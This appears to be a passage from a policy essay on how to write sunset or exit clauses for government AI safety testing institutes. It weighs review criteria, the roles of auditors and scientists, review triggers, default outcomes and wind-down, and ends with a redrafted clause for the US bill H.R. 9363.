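Legislators should be able to end one function without ending the rest, because the reasons for funding each function expire at different times. Under the text prepared for the House Science Committee, the American Center would test AI systems for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also support voluntary standards, check whether companies were adopting them, and compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries. The government will probably have to keep paying for the tests for weapons risks, but a university could take over checking whether companies adopt the standards.

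The clause should therefore set an end date for every function except national security testing. It also has to cover functions that don't exist yet. The bill lets the director take any other action needed for the Center's broad activities, so a director could otherwise start a new programme each time an old one was about to expire.

The main objection is that functions share costs. Suppose an institute spends £20m on secure buildings, computing and management, and £10m on each of four functions. Dividing the shared costs equally would put the cost of two functions at £30m, but ending them would save only £20m. The institute would then spend £20m on overheads to support £20m of testing, and moving the testers into a larger security agency might be cheaper. Reviewers should report how much the government would save and whether the remaining work could stand alone.

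### What should a review test?

A review should ask five separate questions, because each points to a different remedy.

| Test | Evidence to ask for | If the institute fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing need | Whether current models can still do the harm in question | End or shrink the function |
| Additionality | Findings that developers and other agencies didn't already have | Drop the work that repeats theirs |
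| Technical quality | A blind trial with planted flaws, and repeats of past tests | Change the methods or managers |
| Independence | Files on disputed findings, sources of income, reasons for delayed publication | Change the funding, parent ministry or leadership |
| A proven substitute | A year of parallel tests by another body | Transfer the function |

UKRI's recent *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports clear evidence of scientific excellence, but strategic alignment and value for money that were "not yet satisfactory". A choice only between renewal and closure would have suited that mixed result badly. UKRI instead planned to help the institute prepare a reform plan and critical success factors by September 2026, for an independent assessment afterwards. Agreeing on the success factors before the review would have been fairer.

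Whether the tests are still needed is the hardest question, since nobody can prove that a disaster would have happened without them. The institute and its reviewers should at least write down in advance what would show that a test is no longer needed. For example, they might agree to this for a biological test if, for two years, no leading model, even with its safeguards removed, helps a novice more than a search engine does. That condition may never be met, but evidence could show whether it has been.

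To help reviewers measure additionality, a developer could give them a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about before it receives the institute's report. If the institute reports 20 flaws and 14 are on the list, the institute has found six new ones. It may also have told the government about some of the other 14 that the developer had kept to itself, and reviewers should credit that separately. A developer could pad its list with vague entries to make the institute look useless, so each entry would need enough detail to reproduce the flaw.

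A substitute should show that it can do the institute's work before the institute closes. When Congress closed its technology assessment office, its members relied on other agencies that took years to do comparable work. A replacement should run the same tests on the same models for a year, with the same security clearances, and have its own funding for several years after that. Paying for both bodies during the overlap would cost the government an extra £10m for one function, which is a real cost but small beside the £600m in the example.

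### Why are output counts poor tests?

Numbers that the institute already collects, such as models tested or partnerships signed, can be poor measures for an exit clause because they can rise without the work improving. A team with 40 weeks of testing time could spend five weeks on each of eight models or one week on each of 40. The second plan would make the count of models tested five times as high, but the team would miss any fault that takes a month to find. It could also raise the count by treating every version of a model as a new one, or by choosing open models, which don't require negotiating for access.

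The number of partnerships is even easier to inflate, because an institute can add to it by signing a memorandum that gives it no models. The testbed programme in U.S. Senate bill S. 3952 has this weakness, since its measures of success include the partnerships it supports.

Reviewers can learn only so much from whether an agency delivered its planned outputs, partly because an agency can deliver everything it planned by planning less. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA)* (2026) found that ENISA had delivered nearly all its planned outputs. But the Commission didn't have enough indicators to measure ENISA's effectiveness, so it relied mainly on interviews and surveys of people who deal with the agency, who were generally positive.

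Even a count of serious flaws can mislead. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published notes on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This may mean that CAISI adds less, but it may also reflect the British institute's funding, which is almost six times as large, or the companies' choices about whose findings to mention.

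A fairer method is to pick ten past evaluations at random and have an outside team repeat them. The institute couldn't prepare by perfecting only a few evaluations, because it wouldn't know which ones the reviewers would choose. Developers would have to keep copies of the tested models for about a year, which some might resist.

### Who should judge?

Audit offices are well placed to judge need, cost and independence because they don't answer to the ministry that runs the institute and are used to reading files that officials would rather not share. But few of their staff can tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one, and comparisons with other public bodies won't help them much. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, found the overall performance of EU agencies difficult to evaluate because their mandates and tasks vary so much.

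Outside scientists can judge the tests, but most of them have ties to the institute or the developers. They also have no special authority on whether the country should spend £60m on AI testing or on hospitals.

Legislators have that authority, but they may struggle to get the facts. In July 2026 the House of Commons committee on business and trade asked to meet the AI Security Institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that it had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs were away for their party conferences. The institute was probably busy, but a committee that has to wait two months for a meeting isn't ready to decide whether the institute should exist.

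The job is best split three ways, with scientists judging technical quality, auditors judging the other four questions, and legislators making the decision. Suppose closure requires a recommendation from both of two reviewers, each of whom is right seven times in ten. In the earlier example, their reviews are together worth £13.8m, compared with £1.2m for one alone. This holds only if they make their mistakes independently, and reviewers who both relied on the institute's own account would tend to be wrong at the same time.

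Auditors and scientists therefore both need a legal right to see the records. S. 3952 would allow only the company and the Center to see anything the company marks as confidential. Read literally, that could shut out both groups.

The objection to splitting the job is that each body can blame the others. Publishing each judgement under the name of the body that made it would help, as would requiring legislators who reject the auditors' advice to give their reasons.

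### By date or by event?

Governments usually review public bodies at set dates. Under the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), the Commission must evaluate ENISA every five years. In Australia, proposals for new public bodies must include an end or review date within ten years, or within five if the work is short- to medium-term, according to the Department of Finance's *Creating a new government body*.

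AI moves too fast for five-yearly reviews to be enough. In July 2026, Transformer discussed the American government's recent approval of GPT-5.6, and by late September OpenAI had launched two GPT-6 models. If a new generation arrived every three or four months, an institute would test 15 to 20 generations between reviews.

The reviews can also be late. The Commission was supposed to evaluate ENISA by the end of June 2024, but its report came out in January 2026 and covered 2017 to 2023. If a review of Britain's AI institute had also come out in January 2026 and stopped at the end of 2023, it would have covered only the institute's first two months.

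If the government reviewed the institute's existence every year, staff would always be a few months from possibly losing their jobs, and ministers and companies would have an annual chance to threaten them. It makes more sense to review the institute's tests annually and decide much less often whether to keep it. A small panel could run the blind trial, repeat a few evaluations and say what the institute should fix, but have no power to recommend closure. If ten of 100 testers spent six weeks helping the panel, this would take a little over 1 per cent of the institute's working time.

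The auditors should start before the next scheduled date if the institute fails two technical reviews in a row, if it loses early access to leading models for 90 days, if another body proves that it can do the work, or if one developer starts providing more than a quarter of the institute's resources.

A company or minister can deliberately cause some of these events. If losing access to models automatically ended the institute's funding, a developer could close the institute by refusing to share a model. An event should therefore only start a review. When the institute has lost access, reviewers should ask why the developer refused and whether the institute needs stronger powers.

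### What should happen if nobody decides?

An exit clause should specify what happens if legislators do not vote, and that default should avoid the more harmful mistake. National security testing should continue unless legislators vote to stop it. Functions that others could take over should end by default, after enough notice for somebody to take them over.

ENISA has the first kind of default, so it carries on until the EU's legislators act. If the Commission concludes that ENISA's continued operation is no longer justified, it "may propose" a change to the law, but it doesn't have to. This default is reasonable for a body that does dangerous and secret tests. However, a useless testing unit could survive for years because nobody wanted to spend time closing it.

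A guaranteed vote would reduce that risk. If auditors recommended closing or keeping a function, each chamber would have to vote on the recommendation within a fixed time, and a committee chair couldn't hold the bill back. This would also stop a single opponent from ending useful work by delaying the vote. In the United States, each chamber can change its own procedures, so a majority could still avoid the vote, but it would have to do so openly.

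### How should the work wind down?

A good wind-down reduces the harm from a mistaken closure. Suppose closing an institute saves £60m, but the country loses £120m for every year that it lacks an institute it needs. If rebuilding takes five years, the loss is £600m, and closure is worthwhile only if the chance that the country still needs the institute is under 10 per cent. If the government keeps enough staff, tests and records to reopen the institute in 20 months, the loss falls to £200m and the threshold rises to 30 per cent. If the wind-down costs £10m, the net saving is £50m and the threshold is 25 per cent.

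The minister with a 20 per cent doubt about closing the institute would now be right to close it. One in five closures made at those odds would still be a mistake, so the wind-down has to work in practice.

A workable exit clause should begin with about 12 months' notice. The most experienced staff could receive a payment for staying until the end, then move together to another agency that would release them if the institute reopened. Paying 20 people £50,000 each would cost £1m. Some would leave anyway, and others might spend the year campaigning to save the institute, but an orderly closure is worth these drawbacks.

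The institute shouldn't publish its secret test sets when it closes. A developer could train a model on the questions, which would make later scores meaningless, and some might help an attacker. A security agency should keep the test sets, along with the instructions and past results a new team would need to run them again.

The institute should return or destroy companies' unreleased models and internal documents, but keep its own findings. Legal protection for any company data left in its files must continue after the institute closes.

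The institute should finish the evaluations it can and stop accepting models that it won't have time to test properly. If an unfinished evaluation has already produced an alarming result, the institute should tell the developer and the security agencies straight away and make clear that the result is provisional.

The Australian rule requires a plan for closing a body only if the body's task has a clear end. AI testing has no clear end, so the managers of a testing body are unlikely to prepare for closure unless the law requires it.

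### The American clause, redrafted

H.R. 9363 would end the Center's section of the law five years after enactment, with no review beforehand. A fuller clause, assuming that Congress passed the bill in 2027, might read as follows in plain words:

1. The Center's national security testing has no end date. Its other functions, including any that the director adds later, end on 30 September 2032 unless Congress renews them.
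2. Every year from 2028, a panel appointed by the National Academies checks the quality of the Center's tests and publishes its conclusions, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The panel doesn't advise on closure.
3. By 30 September 2030, GAO reports on each function. It covers continuing need, additionality, independence and any proven substitute, and states what ending the function would save. GAO and the panel may see all the Center's records, including confidential company information, if their staff have the necessary clearances.
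4. GAO starts its review early if the Center fails two technical reviews in a row, loses early access to leading models for 90 days, gets more than a quarter of its resources from one developer, has no permanent director for 180 days, or publishes nothing for a year. GAO also starts early if another body passes a year of parallel tests. None of these events ends a function by itself.
5. The commerce secretary may not end or move a function until GAO has reported on it.
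6. Both chambers vote on GAO's recommendations by 30 September 2031. If Congress hasn't settled the future of a dated function by the end date, that function continues for one final year under the same spending ceiling, without new tasks, and then ends.
7. Before any function ends, the Center has 12 months to finish its evaluations, transfer its secret tests and deal with company data. The confidentiality rules remain in force afterwards.

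The end date in the first paragraph matches the last day for which the bill authorises money, so Congress would consider the Center's functions and funding together. Under the original text, the two dates could fall many months apart. National security testing has no end date, which follows the Federation of American Scientists' idea of a permanent core, though the core here is much smaller.

The second and third paragraphs replace the Commerce Department's self-assessment with reviews by GAO and the National Academies. They follow the Federation in using both bodies, but make the technical review annual. GAO would report two years before the end date, which leaves time for hearings and a proper bill.

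The fourth and fifth paragraphs, which have no equivalent in the original, are there because a government can ruin an institute without formally closing it. The sixth replaces an abrupt legal ending with a vote, then a final year that also serves as the notice period. The seventh covers unfinished work and company files, which the original did not address.

The clause would protect the Center's legal authority, but Congress could still repeal the clause at any time or refuse to fund the Center. A future Congress determined to close the Center could do so, though it would probably have to explain why it had ignored or skipped the review.

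### Would a clause help the institute's enemies?

Critics can fairly argue that any exit clause gives hostile governments and companies a way to attack the institution it covers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a version of this argument about the draft Great American AI Act, warning that ending most of the new system after three years would expose it to "volatile political winds". This is a good objection to a sunset clause that sets only an end date.

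But a hostile government can weaken an institution without an exit clause. CAISI had no sunset when the US government acted against it in 2026. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In May the Commerce Department took details of testing agreements with three companies off its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

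Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would help insulate it from political influence. It would make abolition harder, but H.R. 9363 wouldn't have prevented much of what happened in those three months, because the secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term, and publication would be optional. The redrafted clause wouldn't stop a president from replacing the director either, but it would bring in GAO if the post stayed empty or the reports stopped, so Congress would get an outside account of the damage.

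Companies would still have a vote to lobby over in 2031. This drawback is the best reason to put an end date only on functions that the country could do without.

### Does permanence breed complacency?

The opposite worry is that staff who know their institute will survive may stop trying. In 2012 the EU's institutions were settling a common approach to their agencies, following an invitation from the Commission in 2008 (Council of the EU, *Evaluation of European Union agencies*, 2012). The approach allowed an agency's mandate to include either a sunset clause or a review clause. In *EU institutions fail to improve governance of EU regulatory agencies*, Statewatch preferred the sunset clause because it would oblige the EU to consider the alternatives more carefully and justify keeping each agency.

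The EU gave ENISA fixed-term mandates from 2004 until 2019, then made it permanent. The fixed terms made long-term planning harder, and ENISA had trouble recruiting experts partly because it could mostly offer them temporary contracts. The Commission's 2026 report found that ENISA still struggled to fill specialised posts after becoming permanent, and linked this to a worldwide shortage of IT specialists.

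The report praises ENISA's staff for their flexibility during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and doesn't suggest that they grew lazy. If anyone became complacent, it may have been the people responsible for checking ENISA, who delivered their evaluation late and without good measures of the agency's effect. A sunset clause might have made them finish sooner, but it wouldn't have given them the missing data.

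The annual blind trial would probably do more to prevent complacency at an AI safety institute than a distant threat of closure. A team that missed six of ten planted flaws would have to explain why within weeks, in time to improve its tests for the next model.
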